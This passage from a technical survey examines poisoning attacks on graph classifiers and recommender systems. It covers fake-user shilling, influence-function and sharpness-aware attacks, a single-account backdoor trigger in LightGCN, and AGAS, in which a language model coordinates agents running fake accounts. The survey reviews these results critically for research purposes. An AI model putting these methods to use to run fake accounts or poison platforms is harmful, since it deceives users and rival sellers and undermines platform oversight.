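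Defences cut Nettack's average success across the benchmark's three citation graphs from 54% to 24% in poisoning and from 49% to 32% in evasion. The most effective, GNNGuard, reduces the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes. On the Chameleon graph, where neighbours often have different labels, it deleted every edge. No attack on the edges could then succeed, but the model could not learn from the edges either.

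These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed around each defence's weak points. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) had built such attacks for seven defences and found all seven defences weaker than reported, some weaker than an undefended GCN. A certificate would avoid this problem because it proves that no attack within a stated budget can change the output, but the 2026 benchmark did not test any certificates.

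Newer classifiers use language models to process each node's text, which makes them less dependent on the edges. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026), the Nettack attack made five changes for each target. On the PubMed citation graph, a GCN with simple word features then labelled 71% of the targets correctly, compared with 85% for one with the best language-model features.

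Models that rely on text can be attacked by changing that text. *ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on graphs they had not trained on. Attacks on edges cut accuracy by 18% in relative terms for models built on graph networks, and by about 3% for models in which a language model makes the prediction. Rewriting the text cut it by 8% and about 20%, respectively. The researchers had prepared the edge attacks against a GCN, which may explain part of the language models' apparent resistance to them.

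Attackers can also change text and edges together. In one test from *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), changing only the text lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.5% to 84.2%, changing only the edges lowered it to 78.7%, and changing both lowered it to 71.3%.

Little of this protection applies directly to a graph recommender that uses only IDs, because it has no text to rely on and no attributes for a defence to compare.

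### Adding users to a random-walk recommender

The recommender that Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked has no embeddings. To make recommendations for user *u*, it imagines a walker who starts at *u* and moves along the edges of the rating graph, from users to items and back, preferring edges with higher ratings. At each step the walker returns to *u* with probability $\alpha$, which was 0.3 in most of the experiments. In the long run, the walker spends a fixed share of the time at each node *y*, called its stationary probability:

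$$p_u(y) = (1-\alpha)\sum_x p_u(x)\,\frac{r_{xy}}{\sum_z r_{xz}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[y=u]$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the rating on the edge between *x* and *y*, and the last term adds $\alpha$ only at *u*. (The paper's matrix equation lacks a transpose that the walk requires.) The system recommends the items with the highest stationary probabilities among those that *u* has not rated.

The bookshop example shows how filler items affect the attack. Suppose all edges have equal weight and a fake customer buys P and T. A walker starting from Ana can reach T in three steps, through P and the fake customer, with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/12, ignoring returns to the start. From Ben, who has bought only P, the probability is 1/6. If the fake customer buys S instead of P, the walker can reach T in three steps only from Chloe, with probability 1/8. A popular filler connects the target to more people,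 but each connection is weaker because the filler has more buyers, so the walker is less likely to move to the fake customer.

An attacker with *m* fake users, each rating the target and up to *n* fillers, would ideally choose the ratings that maximise the hit ratio. That problem is intractable, so Fang and colleagues simplified it in several ways. They add the fake users one at a time. For each one, they let the ratings take any value from zero to the maximum, instead of only whole numbers. They also replace the hit ratio with the same kind of S-shaped loss as the 2020 influence-function attack, applied to stationary probabilities:

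$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i \in L_u} \frac{1}{1 + e^{(p_u(t) - p_u(i))/b}}$$

The outer sum covers the genuine users who have not rated the target *t*. $L_u$ is the current list for user *u*, and *b* sets how sharply the loss changes as *t* overtakes a listed item. Another term penalises large ratings to keep the number of useful fillers small. Gradient descent adjusts the ratings, recalculating how each one would change every user's stationary probabilities.

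The attack then uses the optimised ratings only to choose the fillers, which are the *n* items with the highest values. It gives the target the maximum rating and draws each filler's rating from a normal distribution fitted to that item's genuine ratings, so that the fake user resembles ordinary ones.

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on 943 MovieLens users and 5,073 users of Amazon's video service, promoting items with at most five ratings. They added fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones. On MovieLens, HR@10 rose from 0 to 0.0042, which means nine fake accounts put the target item in the top ten for about four people. On the much sparser Amazon data, it rose from 0.0001 to 0.0576, or roughly 290 people for about 50 fake accounts. They describe the Amazon result as an increase of around 580 times, but the starting rate was equivalent to only about half a user per target item.

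On the Amazon data, fake users with random filler items raised HR@10 to 0.0317, and optimising the fillers raised it to 1.8 times that. With 5% fake users the advantage shrank further, to 0.2845 for optimised fillers against 0.2500 for random ones. On MovieLens, random fillers did not promote unpopular items at all, even with 5% fake users, while optimised fillers reached 0.0131. Optimisation therefore mattered most where the data were dense and the attack was hardest.

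The advantage also depended on knowing the type of recommender. Against matrix factorisation on the Amazon data, the same fake users raised HR@10 for randomly chosen targets from 0.0001 to 0.4158 at 1%, but random fillers did about as well, at 0.4142.

Fang and colleagues also trained a detector on the statistics of genuine and fake ratings. With 1% fake users in the Amazon data, it caught 78% of their fake users but flagged 7% of genuine users. Removing everyone it flagged cut HR@10 for randomly chosen targets from 0.0625 to 0.0197, still well above the 0.0008 without an attack.

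### One label against many lists

| | Nettack | Fake users in a random-walk recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Output under attack | One label for one node | An ordered list for every genuine user |
| Success condition | Any wrong label outscores the right one | The target item beats the cut-off score, separately for each user |
| Permitted changes | Edges near an existing node, and features | New accounts that rate the target and some fillers |
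| Effect on other outputs | Other labels may change, but none has to | Every list that gains the target loses another item |
| Metric | Share of target nodes mislabelled, with a fresh budget for each | Share of users reached, with one budget for all |

The difference in the last row makes the attacks' success rates hard to compare. Nettack left only 1% of its targets correctly classified, but it attacked them one at a time, starting each time from the original graph. A hit ratio of 0.99 would mean that a single set of fake accounts had put the promoted item in 99% of users' recommendation lists.

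When a recommender shows one item to one user, attacking it is nearly the same problem as attacking a node classifier, because the recommender is in effect choosing a label for that user from the whole catalogue. The seller's task is still harder in one respect, since the recommender has to choose one particular label, whereas Nettack succeeds if the classifier chooses any wrong one. With more users, the same item has to outrank different competitors for many of them. But the users' rankings are linked, so each fake account can raise the item for many users, as the bookshop example shows for Ana and Ben.

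A firmer difference is that promoting one item always takes exposure from another, because a recommendation list has only K places, whereas a classifier can give any number of papers the same label. A rival seller who checks their own sales might notice such an attack even if the recommender's overall accuracy hasn't changed.

### Attacks that cross the divide

Some attacks on node classifiers aim to lower overall accuracy instead of changing a single label. Mettack (also spelled Metattack) works out how each possible change to an edge would affect the model's error after training by tracing the effect back through the training process. DICE, a simpler attack, removes edges between nodes with the same label and adds edges between nodes with different labels.

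Ma and colleagues let Mettack change 20% of the edges in Cora, or nearly 1,100, which cut the accuracy of a GCN with simple word features from about 81% to 75%. In the same study, Nettack cut accuracy on its targets from about 85% to 58% with only five changes per target. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Nettack's targets all had more than ten edges, but they show how much weaker an attack can look when one budget has to cover a whole graph.

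A global attack resembles promotion in that it must overcome many margins with one set of changes. It is more flexible than promotion, however, because misclassifying any node counts as progress. The closest counterpart to a global attack among recommender attacks is an availability attack such as CASPER.

Attacks on node classifiers can also add new nodes, just as attacks on recommenders add new accounts. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that adds nodes with their own text and edges, using up to 120 new nodes on the Cora graph. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) also adds such nodes, to attack classifiers that use language models.

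An attack on a recommender can also target one person. Fang and colleagues describe earlier work in which Xing and colleagues polluted a user's browsing history to change what services such as YouTube and Amazon showed that user. The promoted item then has to score high enough to enter only one user's list, but the attacker has to repeat the work for each additional target.

A more recent attack appears to reach many users with a single fake account. In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in LightGCN. A backdoor is a hidden response that a model learns during training and that a particular input, the trigger, later sets off. Their trigger is one fake user linked to all 20 target items, and the attack is meant to reach a chosen class of users.

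The attack creates the fake user's embedding by averaging the embeddings of the target items and passing the result through a small neural network. That network and the recommender train together on three losses, all built from comparisons like those in BPR. The first makes the chosen users prefer the target items to similar items when the trigger is present. The second keeps the group of items that includes the targets ranked above unrelated items, so that the targets do not disappear from lists before the attack begins. The third is the ordinary recommendation loss. On an Amazon book dataset, the target items' exposure before the trigger was in place fell from 0.0425 to 0.0217 without the second loss, which an operator might have noticed, but only to 0.0403 with it.

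Once Li and colleagues inserted the fake user, the attack succeeded for at least 99% of the chosen users on all four datasets. On average, target items filled 71% to 92% of these users' top-10 lists, so the attack could be obvious to them. The strongest competing method, which added 10% fake users, succeeded for 81% to 87% of them.

Li and colleagues put the harm to normal recommendations at about 5%. They measured it with a metric they call HR@20, which is the share of a user's top 20 items that the user had interacted with, not the hit ratio of a target item. This share fell by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points. On the Amazon data, it fell from 0.2013 to 0.1709, a loss of 15% of the original value.

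The attack's use of a single account is less remarkable because the attacker also takes part in training the recommender. Under LightGCN's averaging rule, the fake user's starting embedding has a weight of only 1/20 at the first layer for an item with 19 genuine buyers. To change thousands of lists with so small a weight, the embedding must be unusually large or the model must have learned to respond to it, and joint training allows both. The competing methods in the comparison add many more accounts but do not train the recommender. An outsider who can only open accounts and buy things can't set an embedding directly, and has to rely on the platform's own training to produce a useful one from those purchases.

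## Fake users: how injected interactions move user and item embeddings

Retraining on fake ratings gives each fake account an embedding that fits its ratings and moves the embedding of every item the account has rated. The number of genuine ratings the target item already has mainly determines how far its embedding moves, and the fake accounts' other ratings determine which users it moves towards.

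### Why unpopular items move most

The effect is easiest to calculate for a recommender that predicts star ratings by matrix factorisation, the kind that Fang, Gong and Liu attacked in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*. Training minimises the squared errors over the ratings that people have given, plus $\lambda$ times the squared length of every embedding. If the users' embeddings stay fixed, finding an item's embedding $t$ is a ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty on large values. The solution is

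$$t = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{u} u u^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_{u} r_u\, u$$

where both sums run over the users who have rated the item and $r_u$ is the rating from the user with embedding $u$.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, every user's embedding is 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. An item's embedding is then the total of its ratings divided by one more than the number of ratings. Ten fake accounts each give the item 5 stars.

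| Genuine ratings, averaging 2 stars | Embedding before | Embedding after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8/5 = 1.60 | 58/15 = 3.87 |
| 1,000 | 2,000/1,001 = 2.00 | 2,050/1,011 = 2.03 |

Getting the popular item to 3.87 would take about 1,650 fake accounts.

With more dimensions, the same thing happens along each direction of taste. Write $A$ for the matrix in the large brackets above. If a fake account with embedding $f$ gives the item a rating of $r$, the item's embedding moves by

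$$\Delta t = \frac{r - f \cdot t}{1 + f^\top A^{-1} f}\; A^{-1} f$$

The numerator is the gap between the fake rating and the rating the model would have predicted. Every genuine rating adds to $A$, so $A^{-1}$ shrinks and the item becomes harder to move. Fake ratings also have diminishing returns. The first of the ten raises the unpopular item by 0.57 and the tenth by only 0.08, because by then the model already predicts a high rating.

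An item's embedding can move a long way without the item appearing in many users' lists. In the example, the unpopular item overtakes the popular one because the model ignores blanks, so users who have never rated the item don't affect its embedding. Recommenders that learn from purchases or clicks can't ignore blanks so easily. WRMF, a widely used form of matrix factorisation, treats each purchase as a 1 and each blank as a 0 with a smaller weight. Suppose there are 1,000 genuine users and each blank has 0.05 times the weight of a purchase. Ten fake purchases then raise the embedding of an item with 4 buyers from 0.07 to 0.22, while the same ten leave an item with 500 buyers at 0.95. The unpopular item again moves much further, but it is still far behind.

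Experiments on this kind of data show the same pattern. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) added fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones to a MovieLens dataset and promoted five films at a time. The hit ratio was the share of users whose top 20 included at least one of the five. Against WRMF, a standard attack raised it from 8.7% to 11.1% when the films came from the most popular fifth of the catalogue, and from 0.26% to 0.49% when they came from the rest. The less popular films nearly doubled their exposure but gained only about a tenth as many users as the popular ones. Lam and Riedl had found that films with few ratings were the easiest to push, but their recommender predicted star ratings and did not count missing ratings as zeros.

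### What filler items add

In the one-dimensional example every user has the same taste, but with two dimensions it matters whose taste a fake account resembles. Suppose $\lambda$ is still 1, and a fake account gives 5 stars to a brand-new target and rates nothing else. The best fit gives the account and the target embeddings of length 2 that point in the same direction, for a predicted rating of 4. Any direction fits equally well, so the random starting values determine the direction. A genuine user's score for the target could be anywhere between −4 and 4 if that user is at (2, 0).

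Suppose the account also gives 5 stars to a popular crime novel at (2, 0). If training updates the users first, the novel moves the account to (2, 0), and the account's rating then moves the target there too. The target's score is then 4 for genuine crime readers at (2, 0) and 0 for gardening readers at (0, 2). With further rounds of training, the target settles at about (1.83, 0). A popular filler works well as an anchor because it has so many genuine ratings that the fake account moves towards it without moving it much in return. Those ratings would also make it a difficult target.

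If the target item already has some genuine ratings, a fake account that rates only that item gets an embedding that points in the same direction as the item's. The fake rating makes the item's embedding longer, which raises its scores with users already inclined to like it. The attacker can target other users by having the account rate filler items too.

The simplest fake profiles follow fixed rules. In a random attack, each fake account rates the target and a random selection of other items, called fillers. The fillers' embeddings point in many directions and partly cancel out. A bandwagon attack uses popular items as fillers, which connects the account to many users, and the attacker needs to know little beyond which items are popular. Xie and colleagues tested a version in which a tenth of the fillers were among the most popular items and the rest were random. Neither this version nor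 the random attack had a measurable effect on LightGCN with the MovieLens data. The hit ratio for the five targets was 4.17% without an attack, 4.16% with random profiles and 4.18% with partly popular ones.

Recipes for fake profiles can be much more effective against models that ignore missing ratings. In the 2018 attack by Fang and colleagues on matrix factorisation, for example, random fillers did about as well as optimised ones. As in the ridge example, a few very high ratings may be enough to lift an obscure item above most of the catalogue, no matter which users give them.

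Adding more fillers strengthens an attack only up to a point. When Xie and colleagues varied the number of items each fake account could choose, from half to four times the average for genuine users, their attacks first grew stronger, then weaker. They attribute the decline to noise from the extra items. The formula for the fake account's embedding suggests a similar explanation, since each additional filler pulls the account towards another taste.

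In *Adversarial Recommendation*, Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018) trained a model to imitate real user profiles instead of using fixed recipes to build fake ones. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The architecture was designed for pictures, so they turned each user's ratings of 3,706 films into an image of 34 by 109 pixels, with one film per pixel. There is no reason for neighbouring films in such an image to be related, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually are. The generated profiles looked realistic but did not yet promote or demote anything. To make them do so, the researchers had to work out how changing a fake rating would change the trained recommender.

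### Choosing profiles that survive retraining

In symbols, the two nested problems of poisoning are

$$\min_{Z}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, X, Z)$$

Here $X$ is the table of genuine interactions, $Z$ is the table of fake ones, and $\theta$ is the set of all embeddings. The attack loss measures how far the target item is from entering genuine users' recommendation lists after retraining.

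Attackers cannot try every possible $Z$. In the MovieLens tests by Xie and colleagues, 60 fake accounts could each choose 38 of 3,232 films, which allows more than $10^{5000}$ different sets of profiles, and testing each set requires retraining the recommender. Attackers therefore treat the entries of $Z$ as continuous, optimize them using gradients, and round the result to valid ratings or purchases. The attack loss depends on $Z$ only through $\theta^*$, so the gradient must include how changes in $Z$ would change the outcome of training.

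Christakopoulou and Banerjee estimated this by experiment. Starting from their generated profiles, they nudged the whole table of fake ratings in each of *K* directions, retrained the recommender after each nudge and measured the change in the attack loss. They took the directions from the table's singular vectors, which capture its main patterns, and set *K* to the table's rank. With 50 fake users, one step could require 51 rounds of training. Starting each round from the previous embeddings made training faster, but the attacker must still know the recommender's model and training algorithm and be able to run them repeatedly.

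Fang, Gong and Liu avoided most of the retraining with two approximations. The first uses an influence function, which estimates how a prediction would change if one training example were missing. For user *k*'s rating of item *j*, the estimated change in user *o*'s predicted rating of the target is

$$\Delta \hat{r}_{ot} \approx \frac{1}{|E|}\, \nabla \hat{r}_{ot}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_{kj}$$

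where $|E|$ is the number of ratings, $\ell_{kj}$ is the model's loss on the rating in question, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_{kj}$ estimates how far the embeddings would shift without that rating, and $\nabla \hat{r}_{ot}$ converts the shift into a change in the prediction. In the ridge example, suppose that all four genuine ratings of the unpopular item are 2 and one of them disappears. The estimate is a drop of 0.08, and a full recalculation gives a drop of 0.10.

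Fang, Gong and Liu used the influence function to find the 400 genuine users whose ratings had the greatest total effect on predictions for the target. They then optimised the attack loss over those users instead of everyone. The influence function does not choose the fake ratings, despite the paper's title.

The second approximation provides the gradient. When training has finished, the ridge formula holds for every item, so differentiating it shows how an item's embedding responds to a fake rating $r$:

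$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial r} = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_u u u^\top + f f^\top\Big)^{-1} f$$

With one fake account in the one-dimensional example, the derivative is 1/6 for the item with 4 genuine ratings and 1/1,002 for the item with 1,000. The calculation treats genuine users' embeddings as fixed. It also ignores how changing a filler rating changes the fake account's own embedding, which is the main way fillers affect the target. The attack recalculates the account's embedding as it runs, but the gradient at each step is only a rough approximation.

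As in the 2018 attack on a random-walk recommender, the optimised values are used only to choose the filler items, here 20 per account. Fang, Gong and Liu tested the attack on about 505,000 Yelp ratings by 11,534 users. Their ten target items, chosen at random, appeared in 0.15% of top-10 lists on average without an attack.

| HR@10 on Yelp, by number of fake users relative to genuine ones | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
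|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack aimed at predicted ratings in general | 2.2% | 16.2% | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Attack aimed at the lists of 400 random users | 2.6% | 16.5% | 41.7% | 65.3% |
| Attack aimed at the lists of 400 influential users | 6.4% | 22.6% | 44.2% | 68.1% |
| Attack aimed at the lists of all users | 6.2% | 23.0% | 43.2% | 68.1% |

With 0.5% fake users, or 58 accounts, a random item went from the recommendation lists of about 17 people to those of about 2,600. Optimisation helped most when there were few fake accounts. It nearly tripled the hit ratio at 0.3% fake users but added only a few percentage points at 5%. Choosing target users with the influence function did little to increase exposure, since aiming at all 11,534 users worked about as well. But it let the attacker aim at only 400 users without losing exposure, whereas aiming at 400 random users worked no better than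 the older attack.

The attack still worked when the attacker guessed the wrong embedding size or had only some of the ratings, although it weakened with less data. Removing the accounts that a trained detector flagged cut the 22.6% to 4.7%.

These effects are some of the largest in the literature, probably in large part because of the type of recommender. The Yelp model trains only on ratings that users have given. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, where the model treats every missing entry as evidence against the item, twice the proportion of fake users produced gains of at most a few percentage points.

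### IndirectAD: promoting one item through another

An attacker with very few accounts may not be able to move an obscure item's embedding far enough in any direction. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a second item, called the "trigger", that is easier to promote to the intended users. The fake accounts choose both the trigger and the target, so the recommender learns to associate them. The term comes from backdoor attacks, but no hidden input activates this attack later. The trigger works more like a filler item that the attacker also promotes.

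The attacker first trains a surrogate model on part of the platform's data. Mao and colleagues used WRMF for this model. To choose the trigger item, the attacker tries one round of poisoning in favour of each candidate and picks the one whose attack loss falls most. Trying all 20,679 books in an Amazon dataset took about three hours and 24 minutes, while trying only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect.

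Each fake account starts with random purchases plus the trigger and the target. Gradient steps then adjust the purchases to reduce

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{trigger}}$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.5, while the attack keeps putting both items back into the profiles. The recommender under attack trains on all the genuine users, including the half that the attacker has not seen.

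IndirectAD raised the target item's HR@20 on Amazon Books from zero to 1.14% for a group of users with similar purchases, using fake users amounting to 0.1% of the data available to the attacker. The closest comparable method, a 2020 attack by Tang, Wen and Wang, left it at zero. With half as many fake users, IndirectAD reached 0.38% and the older attack again stayed at zero.

These percentages represent few people. The group's results are all multiples of 1/1,050, which implies about 1,050 users. The hit ratio of 1.14% with ten fake accounts is then 12 people, and the 0.38% with five is four people. If every book appeared equally often, each would be in about 0.1% of top-20 lists, so the target received roughly 12 times an equal share of the exposure within that group. When Mao and colleagues chose the intended users at random, the hit ratio was 0.40%, or about four times an equal share.

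The attack moved the book towards a few receptive readers but left it near the bottom of the catalogue for nearly everyone else. In a separate test with a similar group, the target appeared in 0.95% of top-20 lists, but its average rank was about 19,700 out of 20,679.

The comparison with zero also makes the older method look worse than it is. In later runs on the same books, with users chosen at random, Tang, Wen and Wang's attack reached 0.31% and IndirectAD reached 0.74%. With half the accounts, they reached 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On MovieLens, the smaller budget was a single fake account, which appeared to raise the hit ratio to 6.2%. That increase is hard to distinguish from noise, because the hit ratio without any attack was 5.4% in one set of runs and 5.8% in another.

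IndirectAD coordinates changes to two items, the trigger and the target, but the target still has to beat the same cut-off scores by itself. Geometrically, the trigger provides a direction in which the target can move. Making the trigger popular may even slightly hurt the target, because the trigger can take one of the 20 places.

Pairing the two items seems to matter more than promoting the trigger. The result stayed between 0.95% and 1.04% as $\alpha$ varied from 0.1 to 0.9. When only 30% of the fake accounts had to include both items, the hit ratio fell from 0.74% to 0.40%, although intermediate proportions showed no steady trend. The choice of trigger also matters. A simpler rule, which picked an item that the intended users already ranked higher than other people did, reached only 0.53% in the test where IndirectAD reached 1.14%.

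### When the real model differs from the surrogate

Xie and colleagues tested how well fake profiles optimised on a surrogate work against other models. They used the 2020 attack by Tang, Wen and Wang, which they call RevAdv and which calculates the gradient through retraining more accurately than earlier shortcuts did. They optimised the profiles on WRMF, then trained several recommenders on the poisoned MovieLens data. The top-10 hit ratio rose by 32% in relative terms when the target model was also WRMF, but by only 16% for matrix factorisation trained with BPR and 22% for LightGCN.

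Using a more complex surrogate did not solve the problem. With LightGCN as the surrogate, RevAdv's top-20 hit ratio rose from 4.9% to 5.3% against LightGCN itself, but fell from 7.4% to 7.0% against WRMF and from 3.3% to 3.1% against the BPR model. Xie and colleagues suggest that the profiles had come to depend on details of how LightGCN combines neighbours. In both cases the attacker had optimised against one trained model, and small features of that model could determine which profiles looked best.

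Their remedy, sharpness-aware poisoning, borrows an idea from methods that help ordinary models generalise. Before each change to the fake profiles, the attack shifts the surrogate's embeddings a short distance in the direction that hurts the attack most. It then improves the profiles against this less favourable version:

$$\min_{Z}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^* + \delta)$$

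Finding the inner maximum exactly would take a lot of computation, so the attack takes a single step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the attack loss. This favors profiles that still work when the embeddings differ slightly over profiles that work only for one precise set of embeddings. The step can be added to existing attacks and increased their running time by about 3% to 5%.

Xie and colleagues ran each test ten times, with different targets and random seeds.

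| HR@20 for any of five targets, with 1% fake users | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, WRMF (same type as the surrogate) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| MovieLens, BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| Gowalla check-ins, LightGCN | 0.99% | 1.65% | 2.13% |
| Amazon books, LightGCN | 0.16% | 0.17% | 0.19% |

The extra step helped most when the real model differed from the surrogate, as intended. On MovieLens with LightGCN, RevAdv alone raised the hit ratio by 0.74 percentage points, barely more than the reported variation of 0.7 points without any attack. Adding the extra step tripled that gain. On the Amazon data, the improved attack added only 0.03 percentage points. For less popular films on MovieLens, the hit ratio stayed below 1% whichever attack the researchers improved.

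Two aspects of the study call for caution. With the extra step, the hit ratios against WRMF and BPR are identical to four decimal places whether WRMF or LightGCN served as the surrogate, which would be a surprising coincidence. The theoretical argument is also weaker than the experiments, because it assumes that the real model's embeddings lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's. Rotating all user and item embeddings together leaves every score unchanged, so two models can make identical recommendations while their embeddings are far apart. Models whose embeddings have different numbers of dimensions cannot satisfy the assumption.

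An attack can also target a specific group of users. In another test, the aim was to promote films to the 1,705 women in the MovieLens data without promoting them to the 4,309 men. For less popular films and a WRMF recommender, the extra step increased the difference between the two groups' top-10 hit ratios from 0.14 to 1.05 percentage points. Xie and colleagues call this a 600% improvement.

### Learning from the recommender's own lists

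An attacker can also build the surrogate from the recommender's outputs, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*. Their method starts with a random item, requests a top-K list from the recommender, picks the next item from that list and repeats the process until it has an artificial browsing history. It then trains a surrogate to return the same lists for the same histories. The surrogate must also match weights that decrease down each list, on the theory that people pay most attention to the first few places. The attack adds items to existing users' histories instead of creating fake accounts, and it favours items that people often choose along with the target.

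*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes AGAS, an attack that needs no surrogate. AI agents run the fake accounts and adapt to the recommendations those accounts receive. A language model coordinates the attack, assigning each account one of four roles in every round: exploring how the recommender responds, behaving like an ordinary customer, promoting the target or staying inactive. Accounts that have not rated the target serve as probes, because the target can still appear in their lists. If the target's position stops improving or the platform seems to be discarding ratings, the coordinator changes the roles.

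AGAS also uses the early rounds to guess the type of recommender. If rating the target directly improves its rank, the coordinator assumes matrix factorisation or something similar. Otherwise it assumes a graph model and looks for "bridge" items, which are popular with genuine users who have already chosen the target. Accounts that rate both a bridge item and the target create short paths between the target and those users' neighbours. Bridge items work much like the fillers in the bookshop graph.

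After 18 rounds, Nguyen and colleagues trained the recommenders from scratch on the poisoned data and measured the target's exposure among genuine users. For unpopular targets in a MovieLens dataset with 943 users, AGAS raised HR@10 from 0.18% to 4.0% against matrix factorisation trained with BPR. Random profiles reached 0.41%, bandwagon profiles 0.62% and the best competing method 1.4%. On an Amazon dataset, AGAS reached 1.6%, compared with 0.6% for the best competitor and 0.04% without an attack. Getting a target into the top ten took about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), whereas some competing methods needed hours of training.

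The size of AGAS's lead is less certain. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ran AGAS and two earlier agent-based attacks with the same language models. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.2% and the better of the other two reached 3.5%, so its lead was 18% instead of nearly 200%. Even with Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, the earlier attacks reached 1.8% and 1.9%, more than in the main MovieLens comparison. If the two experiments used similar data, the main comparison understated how effective the earlier attacks could be. Most of the gain would then come from capable agents choosing the profiles, and less from coordinating the agents.

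The feedback is also harder to get than the description suggests, because a list of ten items gives no information about a target in 500th place. Probes therefore need much longer lists at the start, when the target is furthest from the top. A real platform's lists also do not reflect new ratings until its model has incorporated them, which limits how quickly an attacker can complete 18 rounds. Besides the lists shown to its accounts, AGAS uses the table of genuine interactions as an input, and it cannot find bridge items without knowing which users have chosen which items.

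### What the offline tests leave out

All these experiments add rows to a fixed dataset and retrain a model. They report the number of fake users as a percentage of genuine ones, but a small percentage can still be a large number. Mao and colleagues point out that 1% of a platform with a million users is 10,000 accounts, and even 0.05% is 500. Converting the hit ratios into numbers of people gives a better idea of what each fake account achieves.

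| Attack and setting | Fake accounts | Genuine users reached, before and after | Extra users per fake account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, Yelp ratings, top 10 | 58 | 17 → 2,609 | 45 |
| IndirectAD, Amazon Books, one group, top 20 | 10 | 0 → 12 | 1.2 |
| RevAdv with the sharpness step, MovieLens, LightGCN, any of five targets in top 20 | 60 | 251 → 386 | 2.3 |
| RevAdv with the sharpness step, Amazon books, LightGCN, any of five targets in top 20 | 526 | 83 → 99 | 0.03 |

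The rows differ in data, model and list length, so they can't be used to rank the attacks, but they show how much the effect of each fake account depends on the setting. The accounts also have to interact with items. In the last row, each account could interact with up to 57 books, the average for genuine users, so reaching 16 more people took up to about 30,000 interactions. If the recommender learned only from purchases, the attacker would have to pay for all of those books, unless the orders could be cancelled or refunded.

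None of the studies estimates what an account would cost an attacker. Mao and colleagues list other obstacles they did not test, including registration limits, bot detection, checks on the timing of activity and fraud detection based on links between accounts. They describe their results as evidence about poisoning with a small budget, not about a complete attack on a working platform. AGAS responds to signs that a platform is discarding its ratings, but Nguyen and colleagues tested it on research datasets, not against a real company's fraud team.

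The attackers in these tests also have unusually good data. Xie and colleagues give theirs the full table of genuine interactions, arguing that attackers could collect it from public profiles or APIs. That may be realistic for public reviews, but shops do not normally publish what each customer has bought. Mao and colleagues assume access to part of the data and acknowledge that data from an unrelated platform might work less well.

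Some omissions could make the tests underestimate how well promotion works. In a fixed dataset, genuine users who see the target item never click on it. On a real platform some would, and their clicks would become training data that continued to support the item after the fake accounts had stopped. The size of this effect depends on whether people like the item.

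## Why contrastive training makes unpopular items easier to promote

How much exposure fake accounts can gain for an item also depends on how the platform trains its model. Many newer graph recommenders add a second training goal, contrastive learning, which tends to improve accuracy and gives unpopular items a better chance of appearing in people's lists. This could also help attackers, who often want to promote unpopular items. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, argued that it does, but later experiments have given mixed results.

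### Two views of every node

Contrastive training starts by making two slightly different versions, or views, of every user's and item's embedding. The model SGL makes each view by deleting random purchases from the graph and running LightGCN on what remains. *Are Graph Augmentations Necessary?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimGCL, which leaves the graph unchanged and adds a little random noise to the embeddings. *XSimGCL* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a faster version of the same name that needs only one pass through the graph.

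Training then pulls the two views of each node together and pushes different nodes apart. The usual loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\sum_i \ln \frac{\exp(z_i' \cdot z_i''/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i' \cdot z_j''/\tau)}$$

$z_i'$ and $z_i''$ are the two views of node *i*, rescaled to length 1, so their dot product is a similarity between −1 and 1. The loss falls when a node's two views become more similar to each other and less similar to other nodes. Minimising it therefore pushes other nodes away, and the constant $\tau$ controls how much that push concentrates on the closest ones. At $\tau = 0.2$, a typical value, a node with a similarity of 0.9 is pushed about 7.4 times as hard as one with a similarity of 0.5. The recommender minimises the BPR loss plus a small multiple of this one.

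Pushing nodes apart seems to matter more than altering the graph. On a Yelp dataset, Yu and colleagues found that SGL raised top-20 recall from LightGCN's 0.0639 to 0.0675. A version with two identical views of the graph, which could only push different nodes apart, reached 0.0671. Training with the contrastive loss alone cut recall to 0.0245, because that loss does not pull users towards the items they chose.

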